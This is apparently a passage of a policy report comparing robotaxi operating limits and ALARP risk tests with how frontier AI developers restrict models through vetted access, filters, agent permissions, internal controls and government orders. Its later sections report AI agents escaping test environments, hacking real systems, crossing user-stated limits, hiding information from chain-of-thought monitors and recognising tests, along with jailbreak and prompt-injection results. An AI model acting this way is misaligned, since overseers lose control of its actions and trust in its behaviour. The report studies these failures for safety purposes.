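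The government chose a narrower reform. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), it promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for the nuclear industry by the end of 2026. Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that by the end of September the government was behind on several of the Taskforce's reforms, with some clarifications of risk definitions more than 90 days late. HSE is separately reviewing its ALARP guidance for inspectors, but says it does not intend to change the principles behind the tolerability limits.

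### Restricting what nobody understands yet

A restriction suits a poorly understood system because the operator can impose it immediately, without knowing why the system fails. Waymo narrowed its cars' limits on the day of the San Antonio flood and still had no final software fix when it reported the recall. The cost of a restriction is also easier to estimate than its benefit, because a company knows roughly what it earns in a district, while its estimate of the deaths there could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

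This uncertainty strengthens the case for restriction. Suppose the company thinks the three risks in the table are equally likely. Their average is 0.074 deaths a year, not 0.02, because the high figure raises the average far more than the low one reduces it. The expected benefit of closing the district is then £148,000 and the cost is only about twice that, so the company has to close it even at factor 3. The company could reopen the district if it learned more about the risk.

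Similarly, when HSE sets policy on uncertain evidence, it may give more weight to how bad the consequences could be than to how likely they are. It has also supported bans where nobody could find a control they trusted. Britain banned 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen, in 1967 because limiting workers' exposure was so difficult.

But an operator that doesn't know how its system fails may not know which conditions to exclude. It might exclude the hilly district, which is safe, and allow an ordinary junction where an odd reflection causes a failure. A restrictive definition, which lists only the conditions where the operator has evidence of safe operation, is therefore the safer choice for a new system.

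### Objections to the test

In principle, the test soon stops further narrowing, even though some smaller domain would always be a little safer. In the worked example of a million miles, excluding the hard tenth of the driving prevented 5 serious events. Excluding another 100,000 miles, all of them easy, would prevent 0.1. If the lost service costs the same each time, each event prevented by the second cut costs 50 times as much. HSE also lists as a fallacy the idea that ALARP lets inspectors insist on every possible control.

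In practice, standards can tighten anyway. The Taskforce found that this sometimes happened under ALARP in the nuclear industry. Regulators' guidance contains a benchmark dose of 0.02 millisieverts a year for anyone outside a nuclear site, although the average person in Britain receives about 2.7 from all sources. In 2006 the regulators lowered some dose targets because average doses in the industry had fallen, even though estimates of the risk had barely changed. Designers of one reactor added expensive air filters that cut the dose from emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal limit.

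Under HSE's guide, a strict practice does not become compulsory because a few firms follow it, and a firm may relax a standard that it set above the legal one. Regulators of automated vehicles should say the same. Otherwise, a robotaxi company might reasonably fear that if it closes a road as a precaution, inspectors will treat the closure as the new minimum, and companies will hesitate to narrow a domain quickly if they can't widen it again.

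Another objection is that the calculation leaves out the people who lose the service. A passenger who can't drive may lose a trip to hospital, while the company counts only a lost fare. Slides from a meeting of pipeline operators (UKOPA, 2006) include business losses from a shutdown in the costs, but limit the total to costs that the company itself incurs. The Taskforce likewise found that ALARP does not explicitly include wider benefits to society. HSE does count lost convenience and choice when it appraises its own bans. The gap in the ALARP test is a reason for a regulator, which can consider the passengers, to make the larger decisions about a domain.

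The test handles displaced risk better, because HSE subtracts any risk that a measure transfers to other people. If human drivers took over the trips in freezing rain and caused 0.015 deaths a year, closing the district would save only 0.005. The benefit would fall to £10,000 and the cost would be 30 times that, so the district would stay open even with a factor of 10.

The company that estimates the risk earns more from a wider domain, so it has a motive to underestimate the risk and overestimate the lost income. ALARP partly guards against this by putting the burden of proof on the company. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which applies the same test to nuclear sites, ignores whether a company can afford a measure, so by that standard a struggling start-up would get no wider domain than a rich competitor. Neither rule helps much if the regulator can't check the estimate. Operators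 should therefore have to give the regulator the data behind it, including mileage in each condition, which most of them don't publish.

### Positive risk balance and the careful driver

Engineers also use criteria that compare the system with human drivers. HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), a study by the engineering company and its partners for Britain's Department for Transport, lets a manufacturer base its argument on ALARP, on positive risk balance, or on a French principle that a new system must be at least as good overall as existing ones. Positive risk balance means the system causes less harm in total than there would be without it.

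A service can be safer than human drivers overall and still be more dangerous in some conditions. Suppose human drivers have 5 serious events per million miles in easy conditions and 20 in hard ones. Over the million miles of the earlier example, they would have 6.5 serious events. The unrestricted fleet had 5.9, so its risk balance is positive, even though it is two and a half times as dangerous as human drivers in the hard conditions. If it left those miles to human drivers, the total would fall to 2.9. Positive risk balance is therefore a sensible minimum for the service as a whole, but a poor guide to where its boundary should be.

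Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* avoids this problem by judging a vehicle for the locations and circumstances in which it is meant to travel. To pass the "self-driving test", it must be able to travel there autonomously, safely and legally, so the same car may pass on a motorway and fail in a town. A vehicle first needs ordinary type approval for its technical safety, which the *Explanatory Notes* describe, and then a separate authorisation as self-driving. The authorisation must specify where and in what circumstances each feature passes, how to switch it on and off, and whether somebody has to be in the car ready to take over. The law firm CMS's guide, *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, gives the example of a feature that passes only on motorways in daylight.

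Ministers must write a statement of safety principles for judging what is safe. According to the Act, as quoted in 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the principles should aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and roads safer than they would otherwise be. The second aim is a positive risk balance for the whole country. The first is stricter, because the average safety record of human drivers includes those who are drunk or distracted.

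Requiring a system to match a careful driver rather than an average one can make its domain too narrow. Suppose that in heavy rain the average driver has 4 injury crashes per million miles, a careful driver has 2 and the system has 3. The system fails the standard, so heavy rain is excluded from its domain. If average drivers then cover those miles, there will be one more injury crash per million miles. But an early estimate of 3 could easily be wrong, and the people the cars might hit never agreed to the experiment. The careful driver therefore seems the right standard for a first authorisation, though there is a case for relaxing it once the system's crash rate is well established. Regulators will have to model the careful driver, because crash statistics mostly describe the average one.

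Under the Act, the person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself, but loses that protection if they deliberately interfere with the equipment so that the feature works outside its authorised locations and circumstances. This exception makes sense only if the feature normally doesn't work outside those limits. Tesla's Autosteer, by contrast, could run on a road with junctions without any tampering.

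### Widening in stages

An operator that starts with a narrow domain has to justify each extension. HORIBA MIRA proposed a way to divide this work, originally for low-speed vehicles such as shuttles.

| Stage | Who provides the evidence | What it has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Type approval | Manufacturer | The vehicle drives safely in the conditions it was designed for |
| Deployment approval | Operator | This service is safe on these particular roads |
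| Monitoring | Both | Data from service support the assumptions in both safety cases |
| Change | Manufacturer for a new capability, operator for a new area | The same, for whatever is new |

The last row is an inference from the others. Adding snow would change what the vehicle must be able to do, so the manufacturer would have to extend its safety case. Adding a neighbourhood with familiar roads and weather would mainly be the operator's responsibility, and the operator would have to look for hazards specific to those streets.

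HORIBA MIRA wanted much of the testing done on the actual route. Under its approach, a company that had tested only in Greenwich and Coventry could not get approval for Milton Keynes, because road layouts vary too much for "go-anywhere" approvals in the foreseeable future. Local testing fits Jang's finding that evidence from other cities predicts poorly, but it would be expensive for a company entering dozens of cities. Requiring less of it as the record from similar places grows would be a reasonable compromise.

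Published criteria for widening the limits vary widely in precision. The European drone rules are the most exact, because they tie the population below the flight to the assurance level the operator must reach. NHTSA has given no numerical threshold for expanding Zoox's authorisations, and California has given none for lifting its freeway ban on Waymo.

A condition without a number lets the regulator weigh different kinds of evidence, but it invites argument each time. An operator could avoid much of this by publishing, before each extension, the failure rate at which it would pull its cars back. Waymo ran its cars around San Antonio without customers before reopening there, and such a test is much more informative if everyone knows beforehand what result would count as failing.

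Serious crashes are too rare to measure the safety of a small extension. HORIBA MIRA recommends recording failures that happened to do no harm, such as a car failing to detect a pedestrian who then stays on the pavement. If 100 such failures accompany every serious crash, an operator can estimate the crash rate from about a hundredth of the miles. But that ratio comes from the old domain. An undetected person in the road is far more likely to die on a freeway than on a street with a 25 mph limit, so an operator extending to freeways would have to work out the ratio again.

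Regulators can reasonably ask for more evidence to widen a domain than to narrow it. HSE accepts weaker controls if sound evidence shows that a hazard is much smaller than people thought. But *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, a since-withdrawn HSE circular for inspectors of major industrial hazards, treated relaxing a control as exceptional and dependent on new evidence. For a robotaxi, that evidence should be data on the condition the operator wants to add, such as snow.

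## How frontier AI models are restricted to defined uses and users

Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, restrict the deployment context, meaning who uses a model, for what, with which tools and permissions, and under what supervision. They have no map of the situations in which people use a model, so they can't close off part of it as a robotaxi company does. They use several kinds of limit, which differ in who enforces them and how a breach is discovered.

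| Limit | What it excludes | Who enforces it | How a breach comes to light | What happens then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted access | Everyone the developer hasn't approved | The developer, at sign-in | Account checks, stored conversations | The developer can withdraw access |
| Usage policy or contract | Uses named in the terms | The developer, afterwards | Stored conversations | Tighter limits or a closed account |
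| Misuse filter | Classes of request | Software, during the conversation | The filter fires | A refusal, or an answer from a weaker model |
| Agent permissions | Tools, accounts and actions the user hasn't allowed | The user's settings and monitoring software | The monitor flags an action | The task pauses or stops |
| Internal limits | Some uses of a new model by the developer's staff | The developer | Monitoring, outside evaluators | Staff stop the work |
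| Law | Users or uses named by a government | The government, through the developer | The developer checks its users | The developer withdraws the service |

### Access for vetted users

On 7 April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced a general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview, but did not release it to the public because it was so good at finding security flaws in software. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026). About 50 organisations got access through a programme called Project Glasswing and used the model to look for flaws in their own code.

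By early June these partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which first had to meet its security requirements. It chose organisations where an attack on their code would be especially damaging. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

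The programme then included about 200 organisations. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need such tools, so the programme reached at most about one in a thousand of them. The benefit of the restriction was also temporary, because Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Vetted access mainly gave defenders a head start, and its value depended on how quickly they repaired the flaws they found. Anthropic described checking and patching as the new bottleneck.

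On 9 June, Anthropic released its next model in two versions, with different limits for different users. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone and had filters on some topics. Claude Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners. Anthropic described them as the same underlying model, with some safeguards lifted in Mythos 5.

OpenAI had introduced a similar arrangement in May, described in its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

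| Version | Who gets it | What it will help with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Anyone | General work, with standard safeguards |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber | Verified defenders | Also finding and ranking flaws, analysing malware, checking patches |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | A smaller group, under closer checks | Also authorised test attacks |

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less and did not expect it to be much more capable than the ordinary model. For approved users with trusted access, the safeguards still block stealing credentials, deploying malware and attacking other people's systems.

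OpenAI wrote that wider access depends on greater confidence about who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether they have permission. An identity check establishes only who the user is. OpenAI also requires phishing-resistant logins, because a criminal who took over an approved account would gain its permissions. Organisations can meet this requirement by attesting that they already have such logins.

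In June, OpenAI let security companies in a partner programme build GPT-5.5 with trusted access into products for their own customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). OpenAI vets the security companies, which presumably have to vet their customers. The limit on who can use the model then depends on how carefully those companies check people OpenAI has never assessed.

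OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, was the company's first model to reach the level of cybersecurity ability it calls "Critical". Such a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra to the public but initially reserved its advanced cybersecurity abilities for a small group of testers. Fortune (2026) reported that the group included the US government and companies already in the trusted access programme, but OpenAI declined to name the organisations. It planned to widen access once it was confident that Astra had "the right calibration". Like California's condition for Waymo, this condition includes no threshold that an outsider could check.

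Anthropic has since moved from choosing partners to taking applications. Security teams and life scientists can now apply for access to its most capable model through two separate verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

### Usage policies and contracts

A usage policy is the part of a developer's terms that lists forbidden uses. Like Tesla's instruction about where to use Autosteer, it relies on users to cooperate, and the developer can respond only after it notices a breach.

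Developers need records to notice breaches. With Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' services. It promised to use the data only for safety and to log every time a person looks at it. The records help Anthropic detect attacks spread over many requests, each of which might look harmless.

Some businesses don't want an AI company to store their data, and Anthropic has made some allowance for this. It is developing a system that runs automated checks on conversations stored in the customer's own infrastructure. Until that is available, some approved security customers can keep their existing agreements that Anthropic stores none of their data, even when they use Mythos 5.2. These customers have been vetted, but they use one of the least restricted versions of the model, so for now Anthropic may have the fewest records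 on some of the people who could do the most damage with it.

Developers can also restrict a suspicious account without closing it or changing the limits for other users. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that OpenAI rates as higher risk.

A developer that insists on limiting use by contract can also lose the customer, who may then buy from a company with looser terms. Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US defence department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the department wanted terms that allowed any lawful use. By June the Pentagon had blacklisted the company as "too dangerous for the government's own use", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

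Terms of use are weak on their own, so developers try to enforce some of them in software. Fable 5 had a safeguard that limited its help with building frontier language models, and users could not see when it was active. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic defended the principle of enforcing the restriction in software, arguing that it "avoids accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms", who would otherwise gain an advantage over customers who comply.

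Anthropic had made the safeguard invisible so that it could release the model quickly. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), the company explained that a visible safeguard has to be robust because users can probe it, whereas an invisible one could be targeted more narrowly and block fewer harmless requests. After complaints, Anthropic apologised within two days of the launch and made the safeguard visible, while warning that users might see more false positives. The change seems worthwhile even if false positives increase, because a researcher who doesn't know that a limit is affecting the answers may draw the wrong conclusions from them.

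### Filters that block classes of request

A misuse filter, also called a classifier, is a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers in real time for forbidden content. Fable 5's main filters covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When a filter flags a request or answer, an older, weaker model answers instead and the user is notified. Most people will find this more useful than a refusal.

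The filters also block some requests that Anthropic considers probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin" and says the company made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. With a wide margin, the filters miss fewer harmful requests but block more legitimate work, and someone who gets slightly past them usually reaches only material that was unlikely to be harmful.

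Amazon researchers found a way past the cybersecurity filter within days of the launch, and Anthropic trained a new filter to block that method. The published figures on this and other safeguards are incomplete.

| Measure | Published figure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 sessions in which a filter fired, at launch | Under 5% | How many of those requests were harmless |
| Uses of the Amazon technique that the new filter blocks | Over 99% | How well it blocks other techniques |
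| Fall in biology requests sent to a weaker model after an August update | About 85% | Whether the filter now misses more |
| Requests refused in OpenAI's tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks (attempts to get round safeguards) | 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 91.5% for Astra | How often harmful requests succeed in ordinary use |

None of these is the rate at which the filters miss harmful requests in ordinary use. That rate is hard to measure because a harmful request that passes the filter looks like any other conversation. False alarms are easier to estimate. If the filters fire in 50,000 out of a million sessions, and 1,000 of the million involve a real attempt to do harm, then 98% of the interrupted sessions are harmless even if the filters catch all 1,000 attempts, a problem they share with a car's domain monitor.

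Individual users can also be far from the 5% average. thezvi's launch commentary, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, argues that the filters are worth accepting because the practical alternative was getting the weaker model all the time instead of 5% of the time. That is a good argument for a programmer who rarely triggers the filters, but a virologist got the weaker model almost all the time anyway, because Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology queries blocked.

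Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that refining the model's biology filter before launch would have meant holding back the whole model for weeks or months. After the launch, researchers rewrote the rules for what the filter allows, asked experts to comment, and retrained it. The August update let through far more questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, so Fable 5 still could not be used for professional drug development.

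Anthropic started with a restrictive definition and widened it as evidence accumulated, consistent with the earlier discussion of unfamiliar systems. Its announcement reports the fall in blocked requests and states that the new filter still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research (work that could serve good or bad ends), but it gives no miss rate for either version. If the miss rate had risen, the 85% fall would partly reflect a weaker filter.

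OpenAI's comparison needs similar caution. Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of jailbreak attempts, about a fifth of GPT-5.6 Sol's 41%. However, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes that the prompts in a similar set of tests were designed to beat earlier models, which makes the older models look worse than they would in ordinary traffic. Those tests also leave out the filters that OpenAI runs alongside the model, so the deployed system has more protection than the percentages suggest.

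Developers worry most about a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful help. Before launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for one in Fable 5 and found none. By the formula used for crash-free miles, finding none in 1,000 hours implies with 95% confidence only that such testers would find fewer than 3 per 1,000 hours. Anthropic says hundreds of millions of people use the model, so even if only a tiny share are hostile, they could spend far more time on it than the testers did. Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant, so it also monitors traffic and keeps records.

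The next version, Fable 5.1, was more capable at cybersecurity, so Anthropic gave it a wider safety margin. It still produced fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, though more than the weaker Opus 5. As a model gets better at dangerous tasks, its filter must also improve to keep risk at the same level. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its filters were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

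### What an agent may do

An AI agent can send email, run code or buy things, so limiting the topics it discusses doesn't prevent all the harm it could do. Its limits also include which tools and accounts it can use and which actions it may take without asking.

Users of OpenAI's Dots, always-on personal agents that run on GPT-6 Astra, set much of this boundary by choosing which accounts to connect. Unless a connection has narrower permissions, the agent can normally do anything the account's owner can, so someone who connects an email account to get summaries may also have let the agent send messages. As with Autopilot, the person who sets the limit may not know what the system can't safely do.

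The agent can also go beyond its task while staying within the access it has. OpenAI therefore monitors all use of Astra with tools, inside and outside the company. Its monitoring software checks the model's actions and its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem, and automatically stops activity that looks unauthorised. People using ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may then get a request to review the action. A task run through the programming interface ends instead, because there may be nobody to ask.

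The first of these fallbacks hands control to a person, as a Level 3 car does, and the second stops by itself, as a Level 4 car does. OpenAI warned that the monitor would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious link to cybersecurity, but its announcement gave no rate. Stopping is often safe for software, though stopping an agent halfway through moving files or paying bills may cause problems.

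OpenAI also tests whether models stay within their limits. In one test, software that reviews an agent's commands rejected a command, and the agent could then stop, look for a safer way to do the task, or try to get round the rejection. Astra never tried to get round it. In another test, researchers gave models very hard hacking tasks and placed forbidden targets nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its production safeguards switched off, tried to reach those targets in 56% of cases, and Astra in none.

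Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings, partly because models may recognise that they are being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use.

Astra is also harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. It has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). It could sometimes avoid detection when researchers instructed it to. OpenAI stresses that these were adversarial tests and that Astra breaks restrictions less often overall. But if its breaches are also harder to detect, some of the apparent improvement could come from missed breaches. This doubt applies less to the 56% and 0% figures if the researchers directly recorded attempts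 on the forbidden targets.

Attackers can also lead an agent outside its limits by putting instructions for it in an email or web page, which is called prompt injection. On OpenAI's tests, the failure rate against such attacks fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. An always-on agent that met one attack of this difficulty every day would fail about once a month at the old rate and about once every 16 months at the new one. Even at the new rate, millions of such agents would fail thousands of times a day, so it matters a great deal what each agent can do without asking its owner.

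### Limits inside the developer

A developer's staff use a new model before anyone else, often with fewer safeguards. According to Johnson, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped internal testing environments in the summer of 2026, and some hacked into real systems while pursuing a goal. OpenAI agents taking a hacking test compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems.

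OpenAI later concluded from tests that the safeguards it was then applying to customers, but had not applied to its own test, would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. It paused some frontier training for two weeks and strengthened the isolation of its training systems. It did not restart one large training run until 28 August.

OpenAI now also restricts internal use of Astra. It encrypts saved copies of the model and controls who can access them. Software monitors all work the model does with tools and alerts people who can stop it. Each model must pass tests of its behaviour before staff use it as a coding agent, and its use is restricted at first. OpenAI paused any work that did not meet these conditions until it did.

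As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at improving future models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive proposed legal "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build ever more capable successors. He suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a significantly more powerful model to advance the next one, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

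The essay also announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. The delay is separate from the pause on general release, although some press reports merged the two. Anthropic had already limited internal use of one frontier model while staff tested it and strengthened their monitoring.

Fourteen days is between a sixth and a quarter of the wait that Amodei wants the law to require. The mathematician Olle Häggström finds it hopelessly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumes for the sake of argument that there will be six more generations of models once self-improvement takes off, so the waits would add up to 84 days. Whether that helps depends on what Anthropic does during them. Two weeks may be enough to run prepared tests on a model, but probably not to find and fix an unexpected problem.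 The company can extend a wait if a test goes badly, but it doesn't have to, because the experiment is voluntary.

The exclusion is also hard to define because it depends on the purpose of the research. Work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is safety research, but it also makes the model more useful. The staff who want to use the new model will probably classify their own projects. Outsiders have some chance of noticing a breach, because Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access". The evaluators would need access to records of which projects used the model during the 14 days, and the authority to report what they find.

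### When a government sets the limit

Governments can restrict who uses a model as well as what it is used for. On 12 June, three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received an export control order from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

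The government had excluded foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it could comply only by switching off both models for all users. The French ministry's principle that an automated vehicle must be able to observe every limit of its domain would have been useful here, because an operator that can't observe a condition has to either breach the limit or shut down. The law firm Greenberg Traurig concluded in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that developers and their customers now need to consider controls based on nationality. Such controls would make a future order less disruptive, but would require every user to prove who they are.

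The order followed the Amazon report. According to Anthropic, the technique led Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic tested other models, several weaker ones identified the same flaws, and all of them could reproduce the demonstration. Anthropic objected that a narrow breach should not lead to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and warned that the same standard would stop nearly every release in the industry.

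If the weaker models could do the same work, the breach added little risk, since anyone could have used them instead. But Anthropic had a strong interest in that conclusion, and the government's letter did not explain its concern in detail. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained the new filter. Researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered both extremely strong.

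The public regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, after 19 days. Mythos 5 returned first to a set of American organisations, with the government's approval. The order caused large, immediate losses, and nobody has published an estimate of the harm it prevented.

The trouble arose partly because developers and officials had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since started drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little skill it requires, and how easily others could find it. The first two criteria are rough measures of severity, and the last two are rough measures of how likely someone is to use the technique. The Amazon technique would probably have scored low on the first criterion. With such a scale, the government could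 have set in advance the score at which it would order a withdrawal.

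## Where the comparison between vehicles and frontier AI holds and where it fails

AI companies mostly don't call their restrictions operational design domains, but several safety researchers think the idea should carry over. In an early proposal written for the security company Trail of Bits, *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argued that the risk of a general-purpose model is "intractable" to evaluate because the model has so many possible uses. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no procedure for a generic vehicle. On this view, a developer should assess the risk of each intended use separately.

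Khlaaf's domain has five headings: the application (17 fields, such as law or human health), the people involved, the parts of the system through which harm could arise, the protected characteristics of the people affected, and the organisation's assets. Assessors work through the combinations, list the hazards in each, and rate them by probability and severity. This should help them think of hazards, but it doesn't give the software a limit to check. Shakeri's complaint about road taxonomies also applies, because the headings describe the world and would be the same for any AI system.

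### Safety in a context and safety of a model

McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call the traditional approach "downstream" safety because engineers assess a system's safety in the setting where people will use it. For example, a humanoid robot in a care home needs limits on the force it can apply to frail residents, while in a factory the most important control may be a way to switch off its autonomy before maintenance starts. "Upstream" safety is the frontier developers' approach of testing what a model can do, regardless of how it will be used.

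McDermid and colleagues doubt that engineers can easily judge a component without knowing how it will be used. One of them advised on an electric car motor that could be fitted at each wheel, on the rear axle with two more at the front, or only at the rear. Analysing every arrangement was harder than analysing one specific design. A language model can be deployed in far more ways than a motor.

But some dangers don't depend much on the arrangement. When a jet engine bursts, the fragments can cut power, fuel and hydraulic lines at once, so aircraft engineers analyse it separately as a "particular risk". McDermid and colleagues put two AI risks in the same category: the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and a model's ability to acquire resources and run more copies of itself.

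*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) combines an argument about the system in its setting with an argument about the model. The system argument must also show that the system stays sufficiently safe outside its defined operating context, which few companies have shown for their vehicles. The model argument covers abilities that are worrying in any setting, such as hiding behaviour during tests or undermining human oversight.

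Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, also judge a frontier system's safety "in a given operational context". That context can be as broad as letting anyone with a free account use a model for anything. They want the developer to state who has access, which uses are out of scope and which changes would require a new safety case. If developers can't show that a release that broad is safe, they may have to make the case for specific applications instead.

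The two sides therefore disagree less about whether context matters than about whether "anyone, for anything" is a useful description of it. A reviewer can learn from that description who might cause harm, but it excludes almost nothing, so it does not reduce risk as a robotaxi company does by parking its cars when it snows.

*What's Your Context* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2025) looks at engineers who build other companies' closed models into safety-critical products, such as clinical assistants, and have to vouch for a component whose development they can't inspect. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises frontier safety cases for concentrating on the decision to release. It argues that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not merely because they don't crash in tests. The criticism is fair to much of this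 literature but less so to Buhl and colleagues, who want developers to start the safety case during training and update it after release.

Habli co-wrote four of these papers, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. The comparison has to hold up on its details.

### Describing the boundary

Most of a car's limits can be measured or mapped, although no list of conditions is complete. The limits on a frontier model often depend on the user's purpose. A request to find flaws in a server is legitimate if the user owns the server and criminal if not. The wording may be identical in both cases, so whether the request is within the domain depends on a fact outside the conversation.

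Organisations already set many boundaries that could form part of an AI agent's domain, such as file permissions, account rights and opening times. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) defines a domain for AI agents that includes authorisations and institutional rules as well as physical conditions. In its example, a robot can physically cross a crowded hospital corridor, but hospital policy bars it from doing so at certain hours. Those hours are as easy to check as a speed limit.

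The limits of even a narrow task can be unclear. Habli and colleagues describe how nurses give drugs by infusion in intensive care. The written procedure requires a prescription first, but in an emergency a doctor may give the go-ahead and write the prescription later. An AI tool that accepted only cases with a prescription on the system would exclude the most urgent patients. Its designers would have to study what nurses do as well as the written procedure.

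### Noticing the edge

A car can compare its position with a map, but a chat assistant has to judge from text whether a request falls within its role. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested this judgment in 21 assistants, each with written instructions for one job, such as helping a bank's customers. Each assistant got questions within its job, exam questions on unrelated subjects, and the same exam questions disguised by another model as part of the job.

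| Model | Accepted requests within its job | Refused plain off-topic requests | Refused disguised ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 99.9% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 99% | 98% | 63% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99% | 99% | 29% |
| Mistral (24B) | 73% | 99.9% | 76% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 70% | 4% |

The last three models have open weights. Lei and colleagues report that open-weight models missed an average of 12% of plain off-topic requests and 71% of disguised ones. The 12% seems to describe only the larger models, since the twelve models in their main table missed about 30% of the plain ones.

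All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the two best show that a model can recognise fairly reliably when a request falls outside its role. But a model that refuses 95% of disguised requests still accepts one in 20. Lei and colleagues also found an attack that got past GPT-5 and a Claude model, but they did not publish it.

One failure can also make a language model more likely to fail again. In a test with a human resources assistant, the Llama model refused 99.6% of plain off-topic questions, but only 53% after it had answered a single disguised one. A robotaxi that strays onto a closed road doesn't usually become worse at recognising other closed roads.

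Lei and colleagues added a sentence after each request telling the model to go back to its instructions, which helped some models. Llama's refusal rate for disguised requests rose from 4% to 85%. But the same sentence made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite reject 43% of legitimate requests, up from 3%.

Agents raise a different problem, because they may know the boundary and cross it anyway. *ScopeBench* (2026) describes tests of eight models on security tasks in which the user had stated what was off limits. When a model could reach the goal only by crossing those limits, it did so in 13% to 66% of runs, depending on the model. Models of nearly equal ability crossed the limits at very different rates, so a company can't assume that a more capable model will respect them better. The tests were deliberately hard, and the rates would be lower in ordinary work, where an agent usually has a permitted way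 to finish.

A robotaxi's routing software can't plan a trip along a forbidden road that the developer has deleted from its map. An AI agent can consider any action that its tools and permissions allow, so the nearest equivalent of deleting the road is to withhold the tool or the password. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) distinguishes general-purpose agents, which have broad tools for open-ended tasks, from domain-specific agents, which have a fixed set of tasks and only the tools those tasks need. For domain-specific agents, ordinary software that doesn't have to interpret anything can enforce much of the boundary.

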